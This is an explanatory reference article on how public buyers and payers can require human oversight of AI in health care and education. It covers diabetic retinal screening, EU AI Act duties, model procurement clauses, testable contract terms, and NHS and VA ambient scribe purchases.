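# Human oversight requirements for AI in public purchasing and payment rules for health care and education

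## What a human oversight requirement is, and how public money can impose one

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement that lets a person understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. A human oversight requirement makes human review compulsory for a given use of AI, and public bodies can impose one through purchasing or payment rules, without a law about AI. A public hospital can write the review into its procurement specification, the part of a tender or contract that sets out what a product must do and how the buyer will test it. A public insurer can write it into a reimbursement rule, a condition that a clinic must meet before the insurer pays for a service.

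### One tool, three gates

Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients can lose their sight if nobody finds the damage early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the eyes of people with diabetes every year or two, and trained staff grade the photographs. Several companies now sell software that does the grading. Before such a product reaches patients, a regulator has to permit its sale, a public body has to decide to buy it, and an insurer has to agree to pay for its use.

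The best-known case involving rules on what may be sold is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. Under the terms in the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018), health care providers may use the software to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy automatically, and no clinician has to interpret the photograph. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, according to MobiHealthNews' *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*. The software correctly identified 87.4% of the cases with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those with mild disease or none. The FDA accepted that performance without a human reader, though it made IDx-DR a prescription device. It could have required a reader as part of the permitted use, and that condition would have bound the maker.

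Britain controls purchasing quite differently. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the National Health Service (NHS), does not currently recommend automated grading for diabetic eye screening. It opened new evidence for comment until 3 August 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). That evidence is in a review for the committee, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), which also describes who grades the images. In England a person grades every set of photographs. A second grader then checks the abnormal and unreadable sets, plus a random 10% of the normal ones, and a third settles disagreements. In Scotland software grades the images first, and people see only those it classes as unreadable or as showing some retinopathy. A 2024 proposal would replace the first grader in England with software too. People would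 still check every positive or unreadable result and a random 10% of the negatives.

So two neighbouring programmes use people differently for the same task, and the difference does not come from a law about AI. A purchasing requirement binds the hospital or screening programme, and the maker may sell the product either way.

Payment rules bind whoever sends the bill, usually a clinician. Medicare, the American public insurer for older and disabled people, sets fees for more than 10,000 services based on the time, effort and practice costs each one takes (KFF, *Medicare Physician Payments*, 2026). This method is hard to apply to software that takes no clinician's time. An insurer can pay for a retinal examination only when an eye specialist has read the photograph, or it can pay for the software's report alone. The American billing code set distinguishes assistive, augmentative and autonomous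 AI for reasons like this.

Medicare's 2027 rule on remote monitoring, in which devices send a patient's readings from home, shows how a payment condition can be worded, though the rule is not about AI. According to the National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027*, the agency that runs Medicare stressed that the billing practitioner must keep "meaningful involvement" and that clinics should not bill for services that lack practitioner oversight. A payer could apply the same wording to retinal software. A product that can be sold without a human reader may therefore still need one when a hospital buys it or an insurer pays for it, and in practice the strictest of these requirements applies.

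### In, on and over the loop

People usually describe these arrangements with the metaphor of a loop, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises an action; and in machine learning, the human supplies corrections from which a model can learn. A contract that requires "a human in the loop" could mean any of these unless it defines the term.

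Here a human in the loop is a person who must approve each output before it takes effect. The NHS is running a breast screening trial of this kind with nearly 700,000 women. Two specialists now check each set of images, and the trial will test whether AI allows one specialist to check them in most cases. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* promises that a specialist will still see every scan. In a classroom, a teacher would have to approve each mark that an AI tool proposes before the pupil receives it.

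A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. The English retinal proposal would work this way for the eyes that the software clears. Most of those patients would get a result that no grader had seen, but graders would check the random tenth to find out whether the software was missing disease. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a study in education in which tutors read the records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. The student already has the answer by then, so the tutor's correction mostly benefits the next student.

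A human over the loop sets limits in advance and can revise them, but does not watch individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiology governance committee that restricts an AI tool to certain groups of patients. Similarly, a head teacher might allow an AI tutor for algebra practice but bar it from marking coursework. Terminology varies more for this role than for other kinds of oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) has a related category, "human in command", for the person with ultimate authority over a system.

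In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by asking whether the system would still produce an effective decision without the person. The person is in the loop if it would not, and on the loop if it would but the person could have prevented or changed the decision. A doctor is therefore in the loop when software acts only after the doctor approves, and on the loop when it acts unless the doctor objects within a minute. An older scale of automation puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind because a distracted doctor stops the software from acting in the first arrangement but not the second. Their third type, which they call anticipatory, is close to what this reference calls over the loop.

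Under this test, a mandate that requires a signature puts a person in the loop, however mechanically that person signs. "In the loop" therefore describes a position in a process, not whether anyone looked at the decision. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* goes further, concluding that an approval given as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the metaphor for deployed decision systems because they think it mainly serves to make products sound safe. That seems too strong for purchasers, whose contracts have to specify who acts before whom. But they are right that brochures use the phrase to imply more than it establishes.

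One reason people approve an AI's output without checking it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Experienced professionals are prone to it too. In one mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

### Design, duty, responsibility and appeal

Arguments about oversight often go wrong because people mean different things by the term. A manufacturer who promises "full human oversight" may mean only that the screen has a button for changing the AI's grade. That design permits review but does not require anyone to press the button or even open the image.

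A duty to review obliges a person or organisation to check what an AI system does. The EU AI Act separates this duty from the design that makes review possible. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them, and requires the organisations that use them to appoint competent overseers. The duty does little unless reviewers have the power to act on what they find. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats the episode as a case of symbolic oversight.

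Responsibility is a separate matter. A hospital can name a consultant who answers for every retinal result but may never see one. Patients then know whom to blame or sue. The consultant may also have a motive to insist on better checks, but only if the consultant has some say over them.

Another form of oversight is the right to appeal to a person, which applies only after the decision and only if somebody complains. Under EU rules for online platforms, for example, software may take down a post by itself, and qualified staff become involved afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2025). An appeal is useful to a pupil who knows that her essay deserved a better mark, but much less useful to a patient whom software wrongly clears of early retinopathy, because the disease has no symptoms at that stage and the patient has no reason to complain.

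A doctor who signs 300 AI results an hour has twelve seconds for each. If the software shows her every photograph and lets her change the grade, the design permits review. If the hospital's contract requires only her signature on each result, signing fulfills the duty. Her name on every result identifies who answers for mistakes, and she is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test because no result goes out without her signature.

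The EDPS would call her oversight meaningful only if her involvement improves the decisions. If she accepts results mainly because the machine produced them, the process is in effect automated, and the briefing borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. The Dutch data protection authority similarly expects human assessors to consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not take in, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Twelve seconds leaves her hardly any time to open the patient's history. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on a checklist the EDPS issued in 2026, describes the same gap between a governance document that keeps a person "in the loop" and a workflow that gives that person limited time and information.

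Still, the pace does not by itself prove that the check is worthless, since a trained grader can perhaps dismiss a plainly healthy retina in a few seconds. Counting how many of the software's errors she reviewed, and how many of those she changed, would show whether the check works, but a hospital that asks only for signatures does not collect those numbers.

The signature shifts blame for the software's mistakes onto a doctor who had little chance of catching them. It may also weaken the patient's position. Wilson and colleagues note that certain rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", and a hospital could argue that a result signed by a doctor falls outside that category. Whether the argument would succeed depends on how much weight a court gives to a twelve-second check. Giving patients a contractual right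 to have a person review the result again would reduce some of this harm, but it would not make the doctor's own check more thorough.

### Why governments use purchasing and payment

Public purchasing is an attractive way to require human oversight because governments buy on a large scale. The British government is spending £20 million to put AI tools for chest X-rays into every NHS trust in England by 2029, up from about half now, and a minister promised in *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* that clinicians would remain "firmly in control". If the purchaser writes that promise into the contracts as a testable term, it will apply in every trust, and a supplier who dislikes it will have few other customers of that size. National payment decisions have similar reach. NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, will select a small number of technologies for reimbursement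 across the whole service under a programme described in its *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme*. The first topics include AI tools that examine tissue samples for prostate and breast cancer.

Payment rules are also quick to make compared with legislation. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed its remote monitoring conditions on 16 July 2026 and announced the final payment rule on 4 November, and some of the conditions apply from 1 January 2027. No legislature had to pass a statute or agree on a definition of AI. CMS revises the fee schedule every year, and public hospitals often sign new contracts, so they can drop a condition that works badly in the next revision or contract.

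The same rule also shows how delay and undefined terms can weaken such conditions. CMS postponed until 2029 its requirement that monitoring staff be direct employees of the practice, and it left the definition of "direct employee" to later guidance. A requirement for "meaningful involvement" is open to the same problems. Conditions on public money also bind only those who receive it. A private clinic that sells retinal scans for cash must follow the terms on which the software was authorised, but no hospital contract or Medicare rule applies to it.

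To decide whether to require human review, a government needs to know whether it improves results or mainly delays them. The general evidence doesn't justify assuming that it improves them. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse when the AI was better than the person, and did better when it was not. This is a demanding comparison, because a doctor using AI could do worse than the AI alone and still do better than a doctor without it. But it is the right comparison for a buyer who could let the software work by itself.

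With the retinal software, the value of a human check may well differ between positive and negative results. In an English study examined by the UK National Screening Committee's review, three systems matched human graders at finding disease that needs referral, but they flagged more eyes that did not need it. A person who checks the positives can therefore spare patients unnecessary hospital visits. Checking every negative may find little extra disease, because the software already tends to catch what an ordinary first grader would, and the programme would have to pay for a person's time on every healthy eye. The review found no satisfactory evidence on how either check would affect patients in Britain, and no British study of whether the software is good value for money.

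## Writing human oversight into a public contract

The hospital that got only signatures from its doctor had asked only for signatures. A public buyer can ask for more at several stages of a purchase, and its remedies if the supplier fails to deliver depend on the stage it chooses.

### From the call for bids to the years of use

A buyer who puts human oversight in the minimum specification rejects any bid that lacks it, however cheap or accurate the product is. For example, the buyer would reject a retinal grading product that does not let a grader change its result. This works well for features that a product either has or lacks, but badly for those that vary by degree. A buyer who sets the minimum too high may receive no valid bids.

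Matters of degree fit better in a scored award criterion, which gives bidders marks for, say, how clearly the screen shows the part of the retina that led to a grade. A bidder who does poorly on oversight can still win. If oversight carries 10 marks out of 100, a bidder who scores zero on it beats a rival with full marks by scoring 11 more marks on price and accuracy. The buyer must also copy the winner's promises into the contract, or it may be unable to enforce them.

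Once a requirement is a contract clause, failing to meet it is a breach. Depending on the remedies in the contract, the buyer can demand a correction, reduce its payments, claim damages or end the contract. A clause with no remedy is weak in practice, because the buyer would have to prove a loss, and it is hard to put a monetary value on a grader not seeing an image clearly.

An acceptance test takes place between delivery and payment. The buyer's own staff try the system, and if it fails, the buyer refuses it and withholds payment until the supplier fixes the fault. The buyer rarely has more bargaining power than at this point. For years afterwards, a monitoring duty requires the supplier to hand over records or repeat the test. A failure during this period usually starts a period for repairs, followed by lower fees or termination. But by then the hospital may have reassigned the graders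 whose work the software took over, so ending the contract hurts the hospital too.

Public buyers rarely use these points to control how staff and software work together, according to Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*. They leave it to the vendor. The paper offers a taxonomy of what a buyer could specify, in five dimensions:

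- transparency and explainability
- human oversight and control
- user competence and cognitive load
- accountability and traceability
- adaptivity and behavioural predictability

For oversight and control, the buyer would define which decisions a person must confirm, how to override or suspend the system, where unclear cases go, and which roles hold each power. The other dimensions also matter for oversight. For example, an override button is of little use to a grader who cannot see why the software assigned a grade, or who does not know that a recent update changed its behaviour.

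Abbasi and colleagues then turn each principle into a requirement and express it as a mandatory requirement, an evaluation criterion or an acceptance condition. They follow these through six phases of a purchase, from needs assessment to monitoring in operation. One example is a clause under which a human operator can override every AI recommendation and the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The doctor who signs 300 results an hour could work under that clause without ever overriding a recommendation.

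The paper anticipates this problem, warning that oversight mechanisms can be "technically present but practically unusable" because of a poor interface or time pressure. It recommends scenario-based testing with the people who will use the system, but does not specify how many errors they should catch or how much time they should have. The taxonomy synthesizes earlier literature, and the paper leaves empirical validation to future work, so the taxonomy is best used as a list of questions for a buyer to answer.

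### What the EU AI Act requires of maker and user

European buyers can take some of their answers from the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to supply it in a form that lets the people who oversee it understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system safely. The maker can build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the user to carry out.

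These provisions concern what people must be able to do, and Article 14 requires them to carry out a check in only one case, when AI is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. No similar rule covers retinal photographs or exam scripts, so a hospital or school that wants a compulsory second read has to write it into its own rules and contracts.

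The European Commission's *Article 26* covers organisations that use an AI system, such as hospitals and schools. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the maker's instructions, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. But the article leaves the organisation free to arrange its own staff and resources, and sets no minimum time for a review. A hospital that rushed a well-qualified doctor's reviews could therefore argue that it had complied, though a regulator might answer that the doctor lacked the "necessary support".

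Neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2027 to products covered by Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that the rules depend on were late.

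The National Law Review confirms that education belongs to the first group, so the duties apply from December 2027 to a high-risk system for marking examinations. AI in medical devices belongs to the second group, so the duties apply from August 2028 to a retinal grading product if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

A system already on the market before its compliance date must meet the new duties only if the maker significantly changes its design. This exemption applies to a type and model rather than to each copy, so a hospital could buy a new copy in 2029 of a retinal grader first sold in 2027, and the maker would still not have to meet Article 14. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

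Medical devices may never face the full set of duties. The 2026 regulation lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, and requires it to specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The Commission could use this power to reduce a maker's duty under Article 14 to design devices for human oversight, but not a hospital's duty under Article 26 to appoint competent overseers.

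A separate proposal of December 2025 goes further and would exempt medical devices from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems while keeping them within the Act, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed the removal of duplicate requirements but asked for rules on documentation and human oversight in medical institutions that use high-risk devices (Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The committee's position is not law. A hospital signing a five-year contract in 2027 cannot know which statutory oversight duties will apply to its supplier by the end, so it has good reason to put the terms it needs in the contract.

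### The European model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a ready-made schedule that a buyer can attach to a contract. They are a voluntary working document and do not represent the Commission's official position. The OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026) notes that a shorter version for AI that is not high-risk also covers human oversight.

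Article 7 of the high-risk clauses repeats most of Article 14 of the Act and makes it a contractual obligation for the supplier. Overseers must be able to understand the system, override it and stop it. The practical measures belong in Annex F, which contains only an instruction to describe them. The sentence obliging the supplier to carry out those measures is optional. A buyer can therefore sign the full set of clauses and get nothing more specific on human oversight than the wording of the Act.

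Some other provisions are more useful. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The supplier must keep the logs it controls for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is in default.

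These provisions are weakest in how they connect to money. The definitions say "delivery" happens when the supplier informs the buyer that the system meets all the agreed conditions. The supplier also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Acceptance, payment and liability belong in the main contract. A buyer who attaches the schedule without adding an acceptance test to the main contract may have to pay on the supplier's word, and may be entitled to very little in the event of a "default".

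Similarly, the clauses require logs of events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, but they do not expressly require a record of what the reviewer did.

### Turning a sentence into terms that a buyer can test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. Or researchers can watch people oversee the system and record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

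Checklists are cheap, but a hospital can tick every item while its reviewers miss most of the errors. Empirical tests measure whether reviewers catch errors, which is what the buyer cares about, but they require people who can design and interpret such studies, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues also ask how often to repeat the tests, since an update or a change of staff could make an old result misleading. They suggest using a checklist first and running an empirical test if the result is unclear.

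A purchase contract suits that combination better than a general law does. A regulator needs a standard that works for both radiology and credit scoring, whereas a hospital only needs to know whether its own graders can oversee one product. Hospitals that run their own tests mostly avoid the problem of transferring results between workplaces, but each must pay for its own test.

Suppose a group of public hospitals in the EU is buying retinal grading software, and a trained grader must approve every result. The draft specification's only sentence on oversight is "The system shall support human oversight." Any product with a button for changing the grade would meet this requirement. The table shows one way to replace the sentence. The hospital group and all the figures are invented, and a real buyer would need clinical advice to set its own figures.

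| Aim | Term | Place in the purchase | If the supplier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders catch errors | The hospital's graders review 2,000 image sets, 200 of which carry a planted wrong grade. They correct at least 180 of these and wrongly change no more than 90 of the 1,800 correct grades. | Acceptance test | The hospital withholds payment. The supplier has 30 days to improve the product before one repeat test. After a second failure the hospital may leave. |
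| Graders have enough time | The software never sends a grader more than 120 sets an hour, and it records how long each set stays open. | Minimum specification | The hospital rejects the bid. |
| The hospital can study overrides | For each set the software logs its own grade, the grader's grade, the reason for any change and the software version. | Minimum specification, then contract clause | The hospital rejects the bid. If logs go missing later, the monthly fee falls by 5%. |
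| Graders know the product's limits | The supplier gives each grader six hours' training, which ends with a 50-set exercise containing planted errors. Only graders who pass receive access. | Contract clause | The supplier repeats the training without charge. |
| Somebody can stop the system | Either of two named clinicians can switch it off. Waiting images go to manual grading within 15 minutes, and the hospital owes no minimum fee during the stop. | Acceptance test and contract clause | The hospital withholds payment until the stop works. |
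| Review stays effective | Each quarter the hospital plants 50 errors in live work. If graders catch fewer than 40, both sides investigate. The supplier repeats the full test after every substantial modification. | Monitoring duty | The supplier has 30 days to correct a fault in the product, after which it is in default. |

The limit on wrongly changed grades is there because a grader who rejected every grade would catch every planted error but would also send many healthy patients to hospital.

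The more errors are planted, the more precisely the test measures the graders' catch rate. If graders correct 180 out of 200, their true rate plausibly lies between about 85% and 93%. If they correct 18 out of 20, also 90%, the range is about 70% to 97%, too wide to reliably tell a good check from a mediocre one. Even with 200 planted errors, graders whose true rate is exactly 90% would miss a threshold of 180 almost half the time, so the supplier will reasonably press for a repeat test or a lower threshold.

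The quarterly check is much weaker evidence. Graders who catch 90% of errors would score below 40 out of 50 in only about 1% of quarters. But if their rate slipped to 80%, a single quarter's check would detect the drop only about 40% of the time. The hospital should therefore look at several quarters together before concluding that the graders are performing well. It must also make sure that the software withdraws every planted case before a false result reaches a patient.

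The two checks complement each other in another way. Graders will probably be more careful in the acceptance test, where one grade in ten is wrong and they know they are being tested, than in ordinary work, where errors are rare. The live check tests them at their normal level of attention, though on far fewer cases.

The time limit is cruder, because a grader can leave an image open without looking at it. It allows an average of 30 seconds a set, so graders can pass plainly healthy eyes quickly and spend longer on doubtful ones. It also costs money. At this pace, a programme with 60,000 sets a year would need 500 hours of grading, against 200 hours at 300 sets an hour. A hospital should find out whether it can pay for the extra 300 hours before it promises a meaningful review.

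Override logs are easy to misread without the planted errors. If graders change only 1% of the software's results, the software may be excellent or the graders may have stopped checking. Planted errors help distinguish these two cases because the hospital already knows the right answer. The logs are still useful for finding a grader who never disagrees with the software, or a sudden rise in corrections after an update.

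A power to stop the system can be useless if the hospital must pay for a minimum number of images whether or not it uses the software, because its managers then have a motive to keep a doubtful product running. The term that suspends the minimum fee is meant to remove that motive.

A supplier will object, fairly, that it controls the screen, the logs and the queue, but the hospital employs the graders and sets their workload. If the catch rate falls because the hospital has cut its staff, a penalty on the supplier would be unjust and probably unenforceable. The contract therefore has to specify the test conditions, including the graders' qualifications and workload, and excuse the supplier when the hospital departs from them in live use.

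A purchase contract is limited as a way to require oversight, because the supplier has little reason to complain if the hospital lets its graders rush, and the patients are not parties to the contract. If the hospital's managers later find 120 sets an hour too slow, they can ask the supplier to raise the setting. The public body that funds the hospital can guard against this by making the workload limit a condition of funding and demanding the logs.

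### Whether public buyers can regulate technology

A hospital's purchasing department may not be able to write terms like these. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement law, thinks most departments cannot and that governments are wrong to rely on "regulation by contract". His *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* calls the European clauses an empty regulatory shell. The important content is meant to go in annexes that are blank or nearly so, and the 2025 update changed little.

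He expects buyers to fill the annexes by citing technical standards, negotiating with the supplier or asking bidders to propose their own measures. Citing standards moves the real decisions to standards bodies, whose procedures, in his view, do not reliably protect the public. With any of these methods, the buyer becomes a "rule-taker". Only a few highly skilled buyers could write demanding annexes themselves, and they would hardly need the model clauses. He fears the clauses make other buyers complacent, because a contract with a section headed "human oversight" looks as if it has dealt with the matter.

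The evidence on skills supports Sanchez-Graells. His *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* cites a United Nations working group's finding that public purchasers have little time or space to question vendors' claims. He also cites Britain's National Audit Office, which found that too few people in government had digital commercial skills and that digital contracts were awarded after too little preparation. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because standards were late, confirming that one of the two ways to fill the annexes was not yet ready.

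His alternative is an independent authority that would decide whether public bodies may buy an AI system and would certify the standards behind the purchase. He would slow adoption until governments have built the necessary skills.

The usual reply is that a contract can bind before a statute does. The European clauses, for example, first came out in 2023, when the European Commission told buyers that the AI Act was still under negotiation and that using the clauses was voluntary. A hospital that signed them that autumn gained an enforceable promise about human oversight nearly five years before Article 14 will apply to most AI medical devices. A hospital buying an older retinal product today could gain more than three years in the same way. The independent authority that Sanchez-Graells wants, by contrast, would need its own legislation.

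This reply is right about timing, but it does not answer the objection about skill. A hospital that copies the Act's language into a contract adopts its requirements early, but they are just as vague. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement can pass as compliant, and an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. If Annex F is left empty, a supplier can justify its own choice in the same way.

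Sharing annexes, so that each buyer need not write its own, would partly answer the objection about skill. Sanchez-Graells observes that the clauses cannot go much further without investment in a library of developed options for each annex. A national health service could pay experts once to write the oversight annex for retinal grading and assemble the planted cases, then share both with every hospital. Each hospital would still have to run the test with its own graders, but running a test takes far less expertise than designing one. Exam boards could similarly share marked scripts.

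A shared library would not remove the conflict of interest. The hospital that judges the acceptance test often wants the software to pass, because it has already promised the savings to its finance department. An outside body with access to the logs would be a useful check, even without the power to approve purchases. Sanchez-Graells proposes a stronger institution and would probably consider this one too weak.

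Small buyers have fewer options in the meantime. A single school or clinic cannot assemble 200 planted errors, and a large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for one customer. The school or clinic can still ask for exportable logs, a working way to stop the system and a contract without minimum fees, since none of these requires a statistician. But it will not learn how many mistakes its staff miss from these measures, and it should not tell patients or parents that it knows.

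## Contracts for clinical AI in public health services

National health services have far more bargaining power than a single school or clinic, and several are using it to buy software that drafts medical notes. The software, usually called an ambient scribe, records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts a note for the patient's record, which the clinician corrects and approves. England's NHS and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which cares for more than nine million veterans, both rely on clinicians to check the drafts.

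Unlike someone grading a stranger's retinal photographs, a clinician who reviews a software-drafted note was at the consultation and can recognise an invented symptom from memory. But her memory fades over a day of appointments, and reading the draft alone will not show her what the software left out.

### Note-drafting software in the English NHS

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, tells hospitals and practices to "ensure users review and approve any product outputs prior to further actions". Nothing should therefore enter the record without the clinician's approval.

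NHS England's companion document for clinicians, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, holds whoever uses the scribe accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. The user must check the scribe's notes "every time it is used, within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. Nobody else has to read the note, although a scribe's translation from another language may need a further check by someone who understands that language.

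The mention of time is unusual and welcome, but neither document sets a number of minutes or funds them. Meanwhile, NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) estimates that scribes could save up to 2 or 3 minutes per consultation, and says clinicians could use that time to see more people.

Suppose a GP has 30 consultations a day and an AI scribe saves her two minutes on each. Her practice fills the hour gained with six more ten-minute appointments. If she takes a minute to check each of the scribe's drafts, she now needs 36 minutes a day for checking. The new timetable allows for this only if the practice measured the saving after she had checked the drafts. Otherwise, she must check them in her own time or skim them. According to NHS England, one provider, City Health Care Partnership, protects the time it gains from scribes for education and training.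 An employer could protect time for review in the same way.

Two safety standards divide the preparatory work between the supplier and the organisation that uses the product. Under DCB0129, the supplier must verify that its product is safe and document this in a clinical safety case. Under DCB0160, the organisation writes its own safety case, keeps a hazard log, plans how it will monitor the product and assigns a clinical safety officer. The supplier must also pass the NHS's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria and hold at least a Class 1 registration with Britain's medical device regulator.

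The hazard log is probably the best place for a hospital to address weak clinician review of AI output. NHS England lists output errors and automation bias as separate risks, and a hospital will naturally record the clinician's check as its safeguard against output errors. Automation bias makes that check less reliable, so the hospital also needs a plan for when the check fails.

Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends partly on how easily users can check its output. A product that only transcribes speech probably does not count, because a qualified user can easily verify the transcript. A product that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably does, and functions that make the output harder to verify also make device status more likely. Suppliers therefore have some reason to keep their products easy to check.

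Buyers can find suppliers of ambient voice technology on a national registry, which opened in January 2026 with 19 companies. By October it had 30, according to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026). The registry is not a contract, so hospitals and practices still do their own purchasing. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* explains that suppliers declare their own compliance and submit evidence, including a video of the product at work, and that NHS England's staff make only "preliminary completion checks". The same notice lists "Review for approval - clinical" among the functions a product may have. Being on the registry is therefore weak evidence that a product supports careful review, and it does not show whether clinicians carry out that review.

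Alec Price-Forbes, England's national chief clinical information officer, called the registry a "tactical response" to the NHS's use of the technology, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. That description is fair because the registry spares each buyer from collecting the same certificates but leaves all assurance with the local organisation.

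The local organisation must audit its notes, review incident reports and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These rules also apply during pilots, which may last no longer than four months. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, may also ask whether staff have had suitable training and can report problems.

NHS England suggests that clinicians tell patients "The recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate." Deleting the recording protects privacy, but it means an auditor cannot later compare the note with the conversation. To find out which errors its clinicians miss, a hospital would have to keep a sample of recordings for longer, with a lawful basis and a clear explanation to patients.

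The hospital has a financial reason to make this effort because it cannot delegate its duty of care to patients, so it may be liable for a harmful note even if the software made the mistake. NHS England advises buyers to allocate responsibility and liability clearly in the contract, which may let the hospital recover some of the cost from the supplier.

### The US Department of Veterans Affairs

Federal agencies must apply minimum safeguards to AI that the White House budget office defines as high-impact, such as a system whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect health. VA puts its ambient scribe in this category. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training, and "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability", according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial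 Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

VA's first approach to suppliers, a 2025 request for information, described the clinician's part more concretely. VA sought a product that gives clinicians "the opportunity to edit any AI generated material prior to signing it" (Department of Veterans Affairs, *DA10--Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ (VA-26-00012979)*, 2025). This wording allows clinicians to review the material but does not require them to. VA describes a stronger role to patients, telling them that clinicians "review, edit and approve these notes before they are added" to the record (Department of Veterans Affairs, *Transforming care through conversation*).

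The request required the software to produce a draft within two minutes after the visit, but set no minimum time for the clinician to read it. The limit helps with oversight only if the clinician's schedule lets her check the draft before the next patient comes in, while she still remembers the conversation.

In March 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) invited bids for a five-year contract for ambient AI scribe software, worth up to $775.72 million. Its *VA Solicitation for Enterprise Ambient Scribe AI SaaS Solutions* (2026) covers up to 4.7 million user-months, enough for about 78,000 clinicians throughout the five years. VA planned to choose several suppliers and let its regional networks place the orders. In September, Pennic (2026) reported in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract* that Abridge was one of those suppliers.

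This structure gives VA bargaining power because it has not promised any supplier a minimum order. A region that finds one scribe's drafts hard to check can order another, though it would have to retrain its staff and connect the new product to its records.

Suppliers must also monitor their AI, report on it, propose corrective action plans and disclose changes. Disclosure matters because clinicians who have learned to spot one version's mistakes may miss those in the next, and the product will probably change often, since the licence price includes every upgrade. VA set numerical targets for the help desk, such as answering calls in under a minute. A target for the proportion of errors that remain in signed notes would be far more useful for oversight, although much harder to measure.

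By June 2026, all VA primary care clinicians had access to an AI scribe, according to EIN Presswire's *Ambient Scribe reimagines the VA clinic experience*. Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* reports that clinicians can rate or comment on notes and that a national evaluation team audits a sample. The team can tell what clinicians contribute only if it scores the AI draft and the signed note separately.

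The inspector general was more concerned about two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which VA had not bought as scribes but which staff can use with patient information. Inspectors examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and found that 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes. The tools can do much the same job as the scribe, but VA had not classed them as high-impact, so none of the safeguards applied.

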